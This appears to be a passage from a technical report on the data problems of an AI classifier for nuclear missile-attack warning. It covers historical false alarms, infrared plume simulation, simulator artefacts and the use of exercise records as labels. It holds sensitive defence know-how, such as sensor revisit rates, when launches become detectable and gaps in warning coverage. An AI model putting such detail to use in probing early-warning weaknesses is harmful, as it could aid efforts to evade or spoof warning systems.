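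A classifier would have had data showing only five launches, as Petrov did, but not his knowledge that the system was new. It would also have had the radar data, but a missile from the United States takes ten minutes or more to rise above the horizon of a radar in Russia, so for most of the time available an empty radar screen could not rule out an attack. The team could add the angle between the sun, the cloud tops and the satellite to every recording, which the Soviet designers apparently had not allowed for. Engineers can calculate this angle for any moment from the orbit and the time.

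On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. It climbed to about 1,450 kilometres, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. The rocket resembled a missile launched from a submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. After several minutes of tracking, the Russians saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how serious the danger was.

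That track would be among the classifier's inputs, so the classifier should eventually have reached the right answer too. Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch weeks earlier, which would have prevented the alarm if it had reached the radar crew. The team could add launch notices as an input, but it would then have to consider an enemy who announces a space launch and fires a missile instead.

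Three incidents are far too few to train a model or calculate an error rate, but they could serve as fixed test cases for every new version of the classifier. The recordings from 1983 and 1995 are presumably in Russia, if anyone kept them, so a Western team would have to reconstruct both events from published accounts.

### Nuclear explosions

Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions, about a quarter of them in the atmosphere. Satellites detected only a few dozen of the atmospheric ones. The United States launched its first detection satellites in October 1963, just after it agreed with Britain and the Soviet Union to stop testing above ground, which left mainly French and Chinese tests to observe. The last atmospheric test was China's, in October 1980. No satellite that carries detonation detectors today was in orbit then, so none has recorded an atmospheric nuclear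 explosion.

Even in this small archive, one recording has no agreed label. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a characteristic double flash, and in September 1979 an American satellite recorded one over the far southern ocean. Many specialists believe it was a secret nuclear test, but a White House panel concluded that it probably was not a nuclear explosion.

All of these recordings come from tests, and none would help a classifier that has to report an attack before the first weapon lands.

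### Recordings from retired sensors

Much of the fifty-year archive comes from the Defense Support Program satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* says that the scanning sensor on their successors has twice the revisit rate and three times the sensitivity. The old sensor looked at each spot about once every ten seconds, so it saw a 90-second burn about nine times. The newer one would see it about eighteen times and pick up dimmer exhausts the old one missed.

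The two generations of satellites operated together for several years. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes crews using both during the Iranian attacks of 2024. If both sets of recordings survive, engineers could compare how each sensor recorded the same launch and estimate how the newer one would have recorded older launches. This would not recover exhausts that were too dim for the old satellites to detect, but it might make part of the archive usable for training.

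The barrages also span a change in software. Space Operations Command accepted the new FORGE software after the barrages of 2024 and June 2025, whose processed tracks therefore predate it, and before those of 2026. The team may be able to work around this, because the U.S. Department of Defense (2023) says the satellites send raw data to the ground along with the detections they make on board. If the ground stations stored the raw data, engineers could run the data from the earlier barrages through the new software.

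The current sensors will soon be the older generation. The first next-generation satellite, which Space Systems Command says is designed to detect faster and dimmer missiles, was complete and ready for launch in January 2026. When it enters service, there will be no archived recordings from its type of sensor.

### Two conditions missing from every source

The recordings don't include a launch of many intercontinental missiles at once. Tests launch only one or two of these missiles at a time, and the missiles Iran launched in large numbers were not intercontinental. A team could overlay recordings of single tests, as in the earlier example of the 300 silo missiles, but the result would be partly simulated.

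The public recordings also leave out deliberate attacks on the warning sensors. General Whiting describes Chinese lasers, jammers, anti-satellite missiles and manoeuvring satellites, all intended to disrupt or destroy American satellites, and Russian work on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. In his 2025 testimony, he calls operating through a first strike his command's "most stressing scenario". If anyone has recorded an American warning satellite under such an attack, the recording is not public.

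The team can start from ordinary faults. It can take a recording of a real barrage, delete the data from one satellite, and see how the classifier's scores change. This imitates the loss of a sensor fairly well, but not deception, in which the sensor keeps working and sends false data that look normal. Both could well occur together in a real attack, and the team has no recording of either.

### What outsiders can only infer

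Almost nobody outside the military and its contractors can examine this archive. Outsiders know that satellites send down raw data, that Northrop Grumman used archived tracks for its false-track software, and that the Space Force turned data from the April 2024 barrage into new crew training, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. They can reasonably infer that the military keeps many recordings, but they don't know how many launches of each type it holds, how far back the raw data go, or who checked the labels.

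Outsiders sometimes have to infer that a recording even exists. When a rocket carrying a new warning satellite launched from Florida in May 2021, C4ISRNET could write only that an older satellite had "probably" detected the launch. BBC's *'Sparring in space'* reports that the United States won't publicly confirm whether it warned Kyiv of Russian attacks. American satellites very likely detected those missiles, but no outsider can cite a recording.

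The secrecy is reasonable because a full list of what the sensors detected would also show an enemy what they missed. But it prevents independent reviewers from checking a developer's claim that its dataset is complete. A few exceptions suggest that some of the archive could be released safely. In 2022, for example, the Space Force gave NASA decades of government sensor data on meteors exploding in the atmosphere, which provides real negative examples for a detonation detector.

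### Ukraine's battlefield data

Conventional war, by contrast, has produced a large amount of real combat data. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that on 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that the military would share millions of drone videos and other battlefield data with Ukrainian companies and allied nations for training AI. CEPA's *Ukraine's world-beating combat library opens for business* describes millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and reports the ministry's statement that no other country had done this.

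British companies gained access to Ukraine's combat data in September. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the access is through a platform called Avengers AI Labs and is meant for developing drones. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that up to 12 firms can train models on the data, but only inside Ukraine's protected system.

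Five million frames is only about 56 hours of continuous video at 25 frames a second, although the frames probably come from short pieces of many flights. Even so, Ukraine has thousands of recordings of real attacks, which no nuclear warning archive can have. Drones attack vehicles every day, their cameras film it, and analysts can label the result.

None of this footage would help the warning classifier, because drone video of vehicles and trenches has little in common with infrared data from a satellite. The locked platform is more useful, as an example the US military could follow. It could let outside evaluators run their own classifiers and tests on the warning archive without letting any recordings leave. That would provide the independent checking that Question A now lacks.

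## Building and validating simulated attacks

No one has recorded a mass launch of intercontinental missiles, so a team that wants one in its dataset has to simulate it. EASA's guidance allows this as a complement to real recordings. A simulated recording combines models of the missile's flight, its exhaust, the atmosphere and background, the sensor, and the scenario (how many missiles, from where, in what order). Engineers can check most of these models against real launches, but not the scenario, which the label "attack" depends on.

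### From one rocket to a simulated attack

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Infrared dynamic scene generation of rocket plume observed by satellite*, built the chain for a single rocket seen from geostationary orbit. They started with its flight. Leaving aside drag, gravity and steering, which they also modelled, the engine accelerates the rocket by

a(t) = ṁ × g × I / (M − ṁ × t)

where ṁ is the fuel burnt per second, g is the acceleration of gravity, I is the specific impulse (a measure of how much thrust the engine gets from its fuel), M is the launch mass and t is the time since ignition. Take an invented missile of 36,000 kg that burns 340 kg of fuel a second with a specific impulse of 240 seconds. Its engine provides 22 m/s² at ignition and 51 m/s² a minute later, because the missile has become so much lighter. If analysts have the launch mass of a foreign missile wrong by 10%, the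 simulated missile will be at the wrong height throughout the burn.

The exhaust's apparent brightness changes with height. Liu and colleagues calculated the temperature, pressure and composition of the exhaust gases, then added up the infrared light along each line of sight to the satellite. For the background, they took images from MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, and used a small neural network to sharpen them to a resolution of about 100 metres. They used MODTRAN, a standard atmosphere code, to calculate the light that the air absorbs and emits, then projected everything onto a 256-by-256-pixel camera.

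The model uses a band of wavelengths in which carbon dioxide absorbs most of the heat from the ground, but this absorption also hides the rocket while it is low. Thirty seconds after launch, at a height of 13.6 km, the exhaust made its pixel only 11% brighter than the background. The pixel was 64% brighter at 40 seconds and more than four times as bright as the background at 50 seconds, just before the engine stopped. The model includes the ground and the air but not cloud, so it could not reproduce the sunlit cloud that misled the Soviet system in 1983.

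To simulate an attack, the team adds a list of launches with a time, place, missile type and target for each. The software calculates the light from each missile's exhaust, adds it all to one background, and only then applies the sensor model. This order matters because the light from two exhausts in the same pixel adds together, and a very bright exhaust can overload the detector. If the team simulated each missile separately and combined the finished tracks, no exhausts would merge, and the classifier would train on data much cleaner than any real sensor could record.

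### Which layers real launches can check

| Layer | Real check | What rests on intelligence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Radar tracks of test flights | Mass and engines of missiles seen once or never |
| Exhaust | Engine firings on the ground, measured flights | Fuels of some foreign missiles |
| Atmosphere and background | Years of satellite images | The sky after the first nuclear explosions |
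| Sensor and its software | Calibration, real recordings of single launches | Behaviour with hundreds of exhausts or under jamming |
| Scenario | Arsenal sizes and silo locations | Number, order, timing and targets of the launches |

Researchers have done a lot of work on the exhaust layer. *Infrared signature modelling of a rocket jet plume* (2016) compares a simulation by ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, with infrared measurements of a Black Brant research rocket that flew from White Sands, New Mexico, in 1997. The infrared signature also depends on the missile's height, speed and angle to the sensor, so firing an engine on the ground isn't enough. According to *Static versus Dynamic Plume Infrared Signature Measurements and Simulations*, researchers have to simulate the effects of speed and height, and ONERA set up a series of trials to validate the results.

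*Near Field IR Experiment Launched* describes a US research satellite, NFIRE, and plans for two missiles to fly past it so that the Missile Defense Agency could validate and update its models. In August 2007, the satellite recorded the boost phase of a modified Minuteman II, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Research Sat Tracks Minuteman Booster*. The Missile Defense Agency's *Propulsion-Related Signature Modeling* (2012) describes exhaust models that cover flight from launch to re-entry, with upgrades as laboratory experiments and flight tests supply new data.

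A simulated scene can be wrong even when each of its layers has been checked separately. Liu and colleagues compared their exhaust spectrum with a measured one and found a close match, especially near the wavelengths they used. Their method for estimating the ground's emissivity (how readily a surface gives off heat) was accurate to within 2% on average across 470 measured materials. They concluded that their scenes were accurate and reliable, but they did not compare a finished scene with a satellite's recording of a real launch.

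A warning team with access to the archive could make that comparison by setting aside 40 recorded launches that the simulator's builders have never seen, simulating each one, and dividing the simulated peak brightness by the measured peak. Suppose the average ratio is 1.05 and 36 of the 40 ratios lie between 0.7 and 1.5 (invented numbers). The simulator is then accurate on average, but can be off by 50% for a single launch. In the simulated attacks, the team should multiply each missile's brightness by a random factor from the same range, or the simulated missiles will be more alike than real ones. The result applies only to the missile types among the 40 launches.

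Simulating a launch before it happens would be a harder test, because nobody could adjust the simulator to fit the real recording. The US Air Force plans its Minuteman tests well ahead, so the team could file a simulated recording beforehand and compare it with the real one the day after the launch.

### Missile detectors tested only on simulation

Published work on infrared missile detection relies heavily on one simulator, the Air Force Institute of Technology's ASSET. *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool* explains that researchers needed large amounts of data in which the contents of each scene were known exactly, and that such data is impractical to get from real sensors. Only US government agencies and their contractors can obtain ASSET.

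In *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023), Stumpp, Byrne and George used simulated images because no real satellite data for the task were public. They generated 700,000 small images, each meant to contain one missile-like point of light, and discarded 280,000 that had missing output or a target outside the frame. They trained ten neural networks on a harder subset of 161,000. To measure difficulty, they divided the brightest pixel of the target's own signal by the standard deviation of the background around it. The nine networks that trained successfully found almost every target with a ratio above 10, but their detection rate dropped rapidly towards zero when the ratio was below 5.

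Overall, the nine networks found between 82% and 84% of the targets. One found 82.3% with 0.028 false detections per image, and another found 84.3% with 0.120. Each image was only 128 pixels square, so a full frame from a sensor with 4,096 by 4,096 pixels would contain 1,024 such images. Even the lower rate would mean about 29 false detections per full frame, before any tracking software had filtered them.

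*Unresolved Object Detection Using Synthetic Data Generation and Artificial Neural Networks* (Sinn, 2019), an earlier Air Force thesis, reported pixel accuracies of 90% and 88% in two experiments on ASSET data. Sinn counted 182 settings for the scene and sensor, plus 13 for each moving object, and someone has to choose a value or range for each setting.

In both projects the training and test images came from the same simulator. The results show that neural networks can find faint points of light in ASSET's images. It is not publicly known how much worse they would do on a real satellite's images.

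### What happened when models met real runways

Aviation researchers have measured that kind of drop. Runways are easy to photograph by day, but labelled pictures taken from a landing aircraft at night or in bad weather are scarce, so researchers generate them. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) released a public dataset of mostly synthetic runway images and hand-labelled footage of real landings.

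*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a problem similar to the warning team's. The researchers had 1,000 real training images, all taken by day, and generated 10,000 synthetic ones with a flight simulator, half of them night scenes. They tested each detector on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is much like the stop-sign detector's score but runs from 0 to 100.

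| Training data | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic images only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with a method that makes the model represent real and synthetic runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Synthetic night images almost tripled the night score of a model whose training data otherwise had no night images of runways. This is the best evidence here for simulating attacks. Adding synthetic images also improved the day score. But the best night score was still about 24 points below the best day score, and a method for reducing the differences between real and synthetic images hardly helped.

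The researchers know that the night score was 43 only because they had 200 real night images. Without those, they could have tested only on the simulator's night images, and they couldn't have known whether the score on real ones was 15, 43 or 67. A warning team is in that position for Question B. The runway task was also easier because people know what a runway looks like at night. Every detector in the experiment had started from a network trained on many ordinary photographs, so even the "synthetic only" version had learned something from real images.

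A newer version of the runway dataset shows that a model's performance can depend heavily on which simulator produced its training images. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, generated about 110,000 images with five tools: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. They trained five models on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. The model trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. The model trained on all five sources had the best average score. These tests only compared simulators with one another, so they can't show how any of the models would perform on a real runway.

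The five tools placed runway corners a few metres apart, which was enough to make the labels useless, even though a simulator should provide perfect labels because it stores the position of every object. Bougacha and colleagues had to build a separate table of corner positions for each tool. Two attack simulators could similarly record different launch times for the same missile if one counts from ignition and the other from the moment the missile clears the silo.

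In one test, a detector trained only on runways inside the operational design domain found 4,632 of 8,178 runways slightly beyond its edge, while one also trained on runways from just outside the domain found 7,808. The warning team could likewise train on simulated salvos of 1,100 or 1,200 missiles, even though its domain ends at 1,000.

### Generating data to fill the gaps

LARD 2.0 used coverage-driven generation, in which the team decides what the dataset must cover and then produces it. The team planned ten random camera positions in each of three stages of the approach, for every runway and every tool, or roughly 30,000 images per tool. Between 18,000 and 26,000 remained after quality control, which removed images with faults such as cameras placed inside a hillside and runways with missing markings or rippled surfaces.

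Discards like these can leave gaps in coverage, because they can remove some kinds of attack more often than others. The runs with the most missiles may well be the most likely to crash or exceed a memory limit. A script that drops failed runs would then remove large attacks and leave small ones. After cleaning, the team should recount the runs in each cell, and it should repair failed runs instead of replacing them with easier ones.

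Stefani and colleagues propose that engineers first compare the data with the target distribution and add data where it falls short, then check that every combination of conditions has examples. The check comes last because adding data changes the mix of combinations. For Question B, the team has no target distribution to match, so it can only check that every combination has examples.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built a simulator for aircraft landings, warn in *PASS* that convincing images don't establish that an error model developed in simulation applies to real flights. Researchers often compare real and synthetic images by using a network to turn them into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between the two sets. Zhu and colleagues point out that a small overall distance doesn't show that the synthetic images cover the variety of real ones or keep each type of scene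 distinct. Comparing a model's performance on real and synthetic images gives more direct evidence, but it requires real data for the task.

### Three programmes that simulate what they cannot stage

Other fields also have to prepare for events they can't observe at will. Three of them have relied on simulation for decades, and each has real-world evidence to constrain its simulations.

**Aircraft collision avoidance.** Nobody can arrange hundreds of near-collisions between airliners to test a warning device. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory instead built encounter models from radar recordings of American air traffic. An encounter model is a statistical description of how pairs of aircraft approach each other, including their speeds, turns and climbs. Engineers draw a very large number of simulated encounters from it, run each with and without the device, and calculate

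risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the device / probability without it

A ratio of 0.1 would mean the device prevents nine in ten near-collisions, after subtracting any it causes. The model recombines movements that real aircraft made, so it can produce dangerous encounters that are rare in the recordings. The engineers also learn what to correct from the system's use in service. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that the current system often produces false alerts and that its planned successor is meant to reduce them.

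Even in simulations of aircraft collision avoidance, human reactions are the weak part. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. A simulation that assumes every pilot follows the system would not produce this accident.

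The Missile Defense Agency can fly a target missile and try to shoot it down, but each test is so expensive that simulation has to cover most situations. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, criticised the agency for years for relying on models without full accreditation. Accreditation is an official decision, based on evidence, that a model is good enough for a stated use. Without it, the office could not reliably estimate how well the system defending the American homeland would work. That system first intercepted an intercontinental-range target in May 2017, and there seems to have been no public test against several such targets at once.

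This criticism is relevant to attack warning because the agency had much better data than a team working on Question B would have. The test office objected to extending the models to larger raids even though the agency had data from real flights and interceptors and had measured exhausts.

**Nuclear weapons without explosive tests.** The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in September 1992. Its weapons laboratories now assess the stockpile every year with computer codes, laboratory experiments and the records of more than 1,000 past tests. One of their methods compares a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose that a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy, the code predicts 130, and the uncertainty is 15 (invented numbers):

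margin / uncertainty = (130 − 100) / 15 = 2

A ratio comfortably above 1 supports confidence in the part. Engineers estimate the uncertainty partly by running the code on old tests and measuring how far its predictions differ from the recorded results. The method works best for weapons similar to those that were tested, and a new design would be harder to certify this way.

| Simulated event | Real anchor | What the anchor leaves out |
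|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft about to collide | Radar recordings of real encounters | Unusual reactions by crews |
| A missile raid on a defended country | Flight tests, engine firings | Large raids, an enemy's own decoys |
| Explosion of an ageing weapon | More than 1,000 past tests | New designs, unfamiliar effects of age |
| One missile launch (Question A) | Thousands of recorded launches a year | Types that have never flown, attacks on sensors |
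| A nuclear attack (Question B) | Launches of single missiles, conventional barrages | How a government would carry out a nuclear attack |

Simulations for Question A can be checked against real data at least as good as the data available for missile defence. For Question B, the recordings can be used to check the simulated missiles but not the simulated attack as a whole. An engineer can't calculate an uncertainty like the 15 in the example without at least one real result to compare with the simulation. Simulated political crises might offer evidence about decisions, but they can't be checked against a real nuclear attack either.

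### A reactor with no recorded attacks

A closer parallel comes from nuclear reactors, whose operators worry about hackers feeding false sensor readings to the control room. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, built a detector for such attacks at Purdue University's research reactor. They trained neural networks on eight signals recorded only during normal operation. The networks predict the next readings, and the detector raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from the predictions.

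The team reports an accuracy above 93%, with fewer than 1% false positives. But they also write that realistic data are exceedingly hard to collect because attacks are so rare and can take so many forms. Without real data, they say of existing methods, it is "impossible to validate and test their performance, especially the false negative rates", meaning how often they miss attacks. The same objection applies to the team's own 93%, which presumably comes from attacks they staged. The false positive rate is more reliable because the reactor supplies plenty of data from normal operation.

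Dahm and colleagues can argue from physics that false readings very close to the true ones will escape the detector but do little harm. The detector therefore only has to catch attacks that push the readings far enough to matter, before they reach a dangerous level. The same argument does not work for nuclear attack warning, because a single missile that looks like a routine test could carry a nuclear warhead.

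### Simulator artefacts

A classifier may learn a pattern that exists only in the simulator. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) describes 20,000 synthetic infrared scenes in which the software made the drone brighter whenever the background was darker. This is a reasonable way to maintain contrast, but a real drone's heat doesn't depend on the background. A model trained on these scenes could learn the rule, and it would have fewer examples of drones that hardly stand out.

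For Question B the problem is much worse, because every "attack" is simulated. Suppose the training set contains 3,600 simulated attacks and 3,600 recorded sets of launches labelled "no attack". The easiest way to separate them is to recognise the simulator, perhaps from noise that is slightly too smooth. A classifier that did this would get a perfect score on a test set built the same way. But it would give a real attack a score near 0, because the data would come from a real sensor.

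The team can check for clues that give away simulated launches by training a discriminator to tell them from recorded launches of the same missile type. Ideally, the discriminator is right about half the time, which is no better than chance. If it is right 95% of the time, the warning classifier could be using the same clues. The discriminator may miss a clue that the classifier finds, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that the simulations are free of them.

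The most important remedy is to prevent an example's origin from revealing its label. The team should simulate harmless events too, including missile tests, conventional barrages and sensor faults, and process them with the same software as the attacks. If the classifier gives simulated missile tests high scores, it has probably learned to recognise the simulator.

Inserting simulated exhausts into real backgrounds also helps, since the clouds, terrain and sensor noise are then real. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists MIST, a 2026 dataset that blends moving synthetic targets into real infrared scenes. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a much larger dataset, with 3.6 million simulated methane plumes across 240,000 tiles of satellite data. The researchers had too few labelled real plumes to check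 directly whether the simulated ones were realistic, so they inferred this from their model's good performance on real observations.

That inference is fair for methane, and it would work for single missile launches. It can't be made for attacks, because there are no real observations on which to test the model. Pasting an exhaust into a finished image also leaves out the way a real exhaust lights up nearby cloud and may overload the detector. These omissions would add up in a scene with 300 exhausts.

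### Errors shared by training and test data

Researchers often train and test a model on data from the same simulation. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025), for example, simulated a manoeuvring missile's flight, trained a model on 80% of the trajectory data and tested it on the other 20%. If the simulated missile turns more gently than a real one, the model will learn gentle turns and score better on the test for predicting them.

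Such an error shows up only when the test data come from a different source than the training data, as when the X-Plane model was tested on images from other tools. A warning team could ask two groups to build simulators without sharing code, then train a classifier on one simulator and test it on the other. Suppose the classifier catches 98% of attacks from the simulator it was trained on and 74% from the other (invented numbers). The team would learn that the 98% was partly an artefact of the first simulator, but not which simulator is more realistic.

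Training on both simulators would probably raise both scores, but then the team would need a third simulator for an independent test. Two different simulators may also not be independent of each other. In the runway experiments, models trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps did fairly well on each other's images, because both tools drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Two missile simulators might both use MODTRAN to model the atmosphere and the same intelligence estimate for an enemy's engines. Before counting the second simulator as a separate check, the team should list every code, dataset and estimate the two share.

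Testing on held-out real launches is the stronger remedy where such launches exist, because they share none of the simulator's errors. These tests can reveal a wrong burn time or a missing cloud effect, but not a wrong assumption about how many missiles an enemy would fire, because simulating a single launch doesn't involve that assumption.

### Scenario writers' beliefs as labels

The classifier learns the scenario writers' assumptions about an attack as if they were recorded data, and experts have been badly wrong about such things before. Around 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate of missiles in place to between 10 and 25. A team writing scenarios in 1960 would have simulated a far larger salvo than the Soviet Union could have fired,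 and might have left out a small, feasible one.

This failure is the hardest to see, because better physics and more simulators don't affect it. One sign of it is disagreement between scenario authors. The team could have two groups write scenarios separately, then train the classifier on the first group's attacks and test it on the second's. Each group should also label the other's scenarios without seeing the original labels. If the groups disagree about one in five scenarios, the classifier's output for those cases can't be more reliable than the disputed labels. Even where the groups agree, both may be wrong.

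Another remedy is to vary the unknown parts of the scenario widely. Chigot and colleagues describe domain randomisation, which varies simulated images so much, without trying to make them realistic, that real ones look like another variation. The warning team could randomly choose the targets, the order of launches and the time between them, within physical limits. The classifier then couldn't rely on silos being hit first or on all the missiles leaving within five minutes.

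However, a classifier trained on random attacks would ignore a pattern even if a real enemy followed it. Someone also has to choose the limits for the random attacks. If every one contains at least ten missiles, the classifier may learn that nine missiles are not an attack.

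## Using exercises and war games as data

Engineers can check every part of a simulated attack against real launches except the scenario. Records of military exercises show how trained warning crews respond when they use real equipment to practise for a nuclear attack. But planners on the crews' own side write the attack scenarios, and the crews usually know that no missiles are coming.

### What an exercise record contains

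In a warning exercise, controllers feed scripted sensor messages into the warning equipment. Crews assess the messages on their displays, talk to other command posts and report how confident they are. The equipment can log the times of these actions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Pentagon memos, describes one large test with simulated data. The organisers notified all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in NORAD's command centre to show that a test was running, and kept a voice line open to all users.

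| Part of the record | What a model could learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted sensor messages | Message formats, and the load a mass attack puts on the computers | The heat and radar signals of real missiles |
| Crews' assessments | How crews apply their procedures | How they would judge the same display if it might be real |
| Timings | How long checks and calls take | Delays from fear, disbelief or damaged equipment |
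| Calls between command posts | Who asks whom for confirmation | An enemy's interference with the lines |
| The script | What the crews' own planners expect | The enemy's actual plan |

Scripted messages that enter the system after the sensors don't come from a satellite or radar detection, so they lack the merged exhausts and sunlit cloud of a real scene. The team should therefore leave them out of the training set for Question A. They are more useful for testing the software around Question B. Engineers can replay an exercise with several hundred tracks and check that the classifier handles the load and produces a score in time for the crew to use it.

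An exercise script, like a simulated attack, depends on intelligence about the enemy. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that a model trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. An exercise archive could easily have the same bias, because planners probably write most of their scripts about the enemy that worries them most.

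### The alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning displays. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a report to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The simulated attack somehow reached the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A later National Security Archive posting reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown reports that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles.

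| Time from the first warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Displays show a mass attack, and crews begin their alert procedures |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice anomalies |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's own staff begin to notice inconsistencies |
| 3 minutes | The test data stop |
| Under 6 minutes | Senior officers in an emergency conference judge the warning false |
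| 8 minutes | NORAD gives its assessment that no attack is under way |

The three-minute and eight-minute figures come from the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and the others come from Brown. The last two rows may refer to different decisions, or the two accounts may conflict.

Officers recognised the error because Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, as well as the version that NORAD's computers had processed. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches.

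By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Smith gives a more alarming account in an Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, in which command centres notified the president and the United States began to ready its nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but Hart and Goldwater (1980) support Brown's account in a Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that no one had ever convened a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the president.

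In the best-known version of the story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, is told in a 3 a.m. call that 2,200 missiles are coming. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, published it as Brzezinski's recollection and dated it to November 1979. The call may instead have come during the faulty-chip alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time and put stray 2s on the displays.

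The exact cause is still unknown. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Smith writes that testers meant to use an off-line backup but ran the simulation on the operational system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that official investigators could not reproduce the failure of the Message Generator Recorder, the device involved. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

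Brown told Carter that a new rule had made a recurrence impossible. Nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. But test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, during a trial of a new radar in California that was not yet in service, a computer treated one simulated target as real. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real data. The Joint Chiefs' staff wrote that the operator in Australia had made the error, while the Pentagon's research chief wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had ordered the wrong setting. No forces reacted in either case. On 6 March, everyone knew about the mistake at once because of the advance notice, the lights and the open voice line.

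The lasting fix was to move testing off the live system and into a separate building. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes a $16 million test facility away from the operational computers, with equipment that worked the same way. The facility began operating in September 1980, and GAO concluded that moving the testing there should keep this type of false alert from recurring.

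The warning classifier would have needed data directly from the sensors to avoid the mistake, as it would have in the 1980 alarm. With only the output of NORAD's computers, it would probably have given the test data a very high score on Question B, because its training examples of attacks would also be simulated.

### Keeping exercise data labelled and apart

In a live system, a rule about advance notice or a correctly set switch is weak protection, because one mistake defeats it. Physical separation is stronger, and it also helps if test messages can't be mistaken for warnings. Until June 1980, NORAD checked its communication lines with attack messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, so a faulty chip produced a false attack report just by changing a digit. GAO reports that NORAD then switched to ordinary communications test messages.

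A training archive needs the same care. An analyst who copies an exercise file into a folder of recordings and loses its label has repeated the 1979 error, with the difference that nobody may notice for years. Each record should permanently carry the facts needed to interpret it, as in this entry for the 1979 alarm:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin of the messages | Simulated |
| Point of entry | NORAD's computers, after the sensors |
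| Scripted event | Mass Soviet missile attack |
| Did the crews know it was a test? | No |
| Crews' verdict | False, in under six minutes |
| Direct sensor data | Sensors working, no launches |
| Actual event | No attack |

One label is not enough for this record, because the script describes an attack but none took place. If the classifier receives only the processed messages, either label could mislead it, because a real attack could produce the same messages. If it also receives the direct sensor data, "no attack" is correct, and the classifier can learn from the mismatch between the messages and the sensor data.

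The exercise marker must stay with the record, but the classifier should not receive it as an input. Otherwise the classifier may learn to treat the marker as a sign of attack, when on a live system it indicates that the message is not a real attack. Separate software should read the marker and keep test messages off the live displays.

The team also has to count scripts rather than sessions. If twelve crews work through one script, the archive has twelve examples of how crews respond but only one example of an attack. All twelve sessions belong in the same set, just as two satellites' recordings of one launch do.

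### Crews' judgements as labels

A crew's verdict in an exercise depends on what the crew expected as well as on what the display showed. This is a problem if a team uses these verdicts as labels for Question B, even though they are the judgements of the people who would do the job.

Suppose that a certain display is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times (all the numbers here are invented). A crew that reasons correctly updates its odds of an attack like this:

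odds after the display = odds before the display × 1,000

In an exercise, the crew might expect an attack with odds of 9 to 1. A display that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises them to 9,000 to 1, and the crew reports an attack. On an ordinary night, the odds beforehand might be 1 to 1,000,000. The same display raises them to only 1 to 1,000, so the crew should look for a fault. Both crews reasoned correctly, but they would give the same data opposite labels. A classifier trained on the exercise verdicts would report an attack on as little evidence as a crew that expected one.

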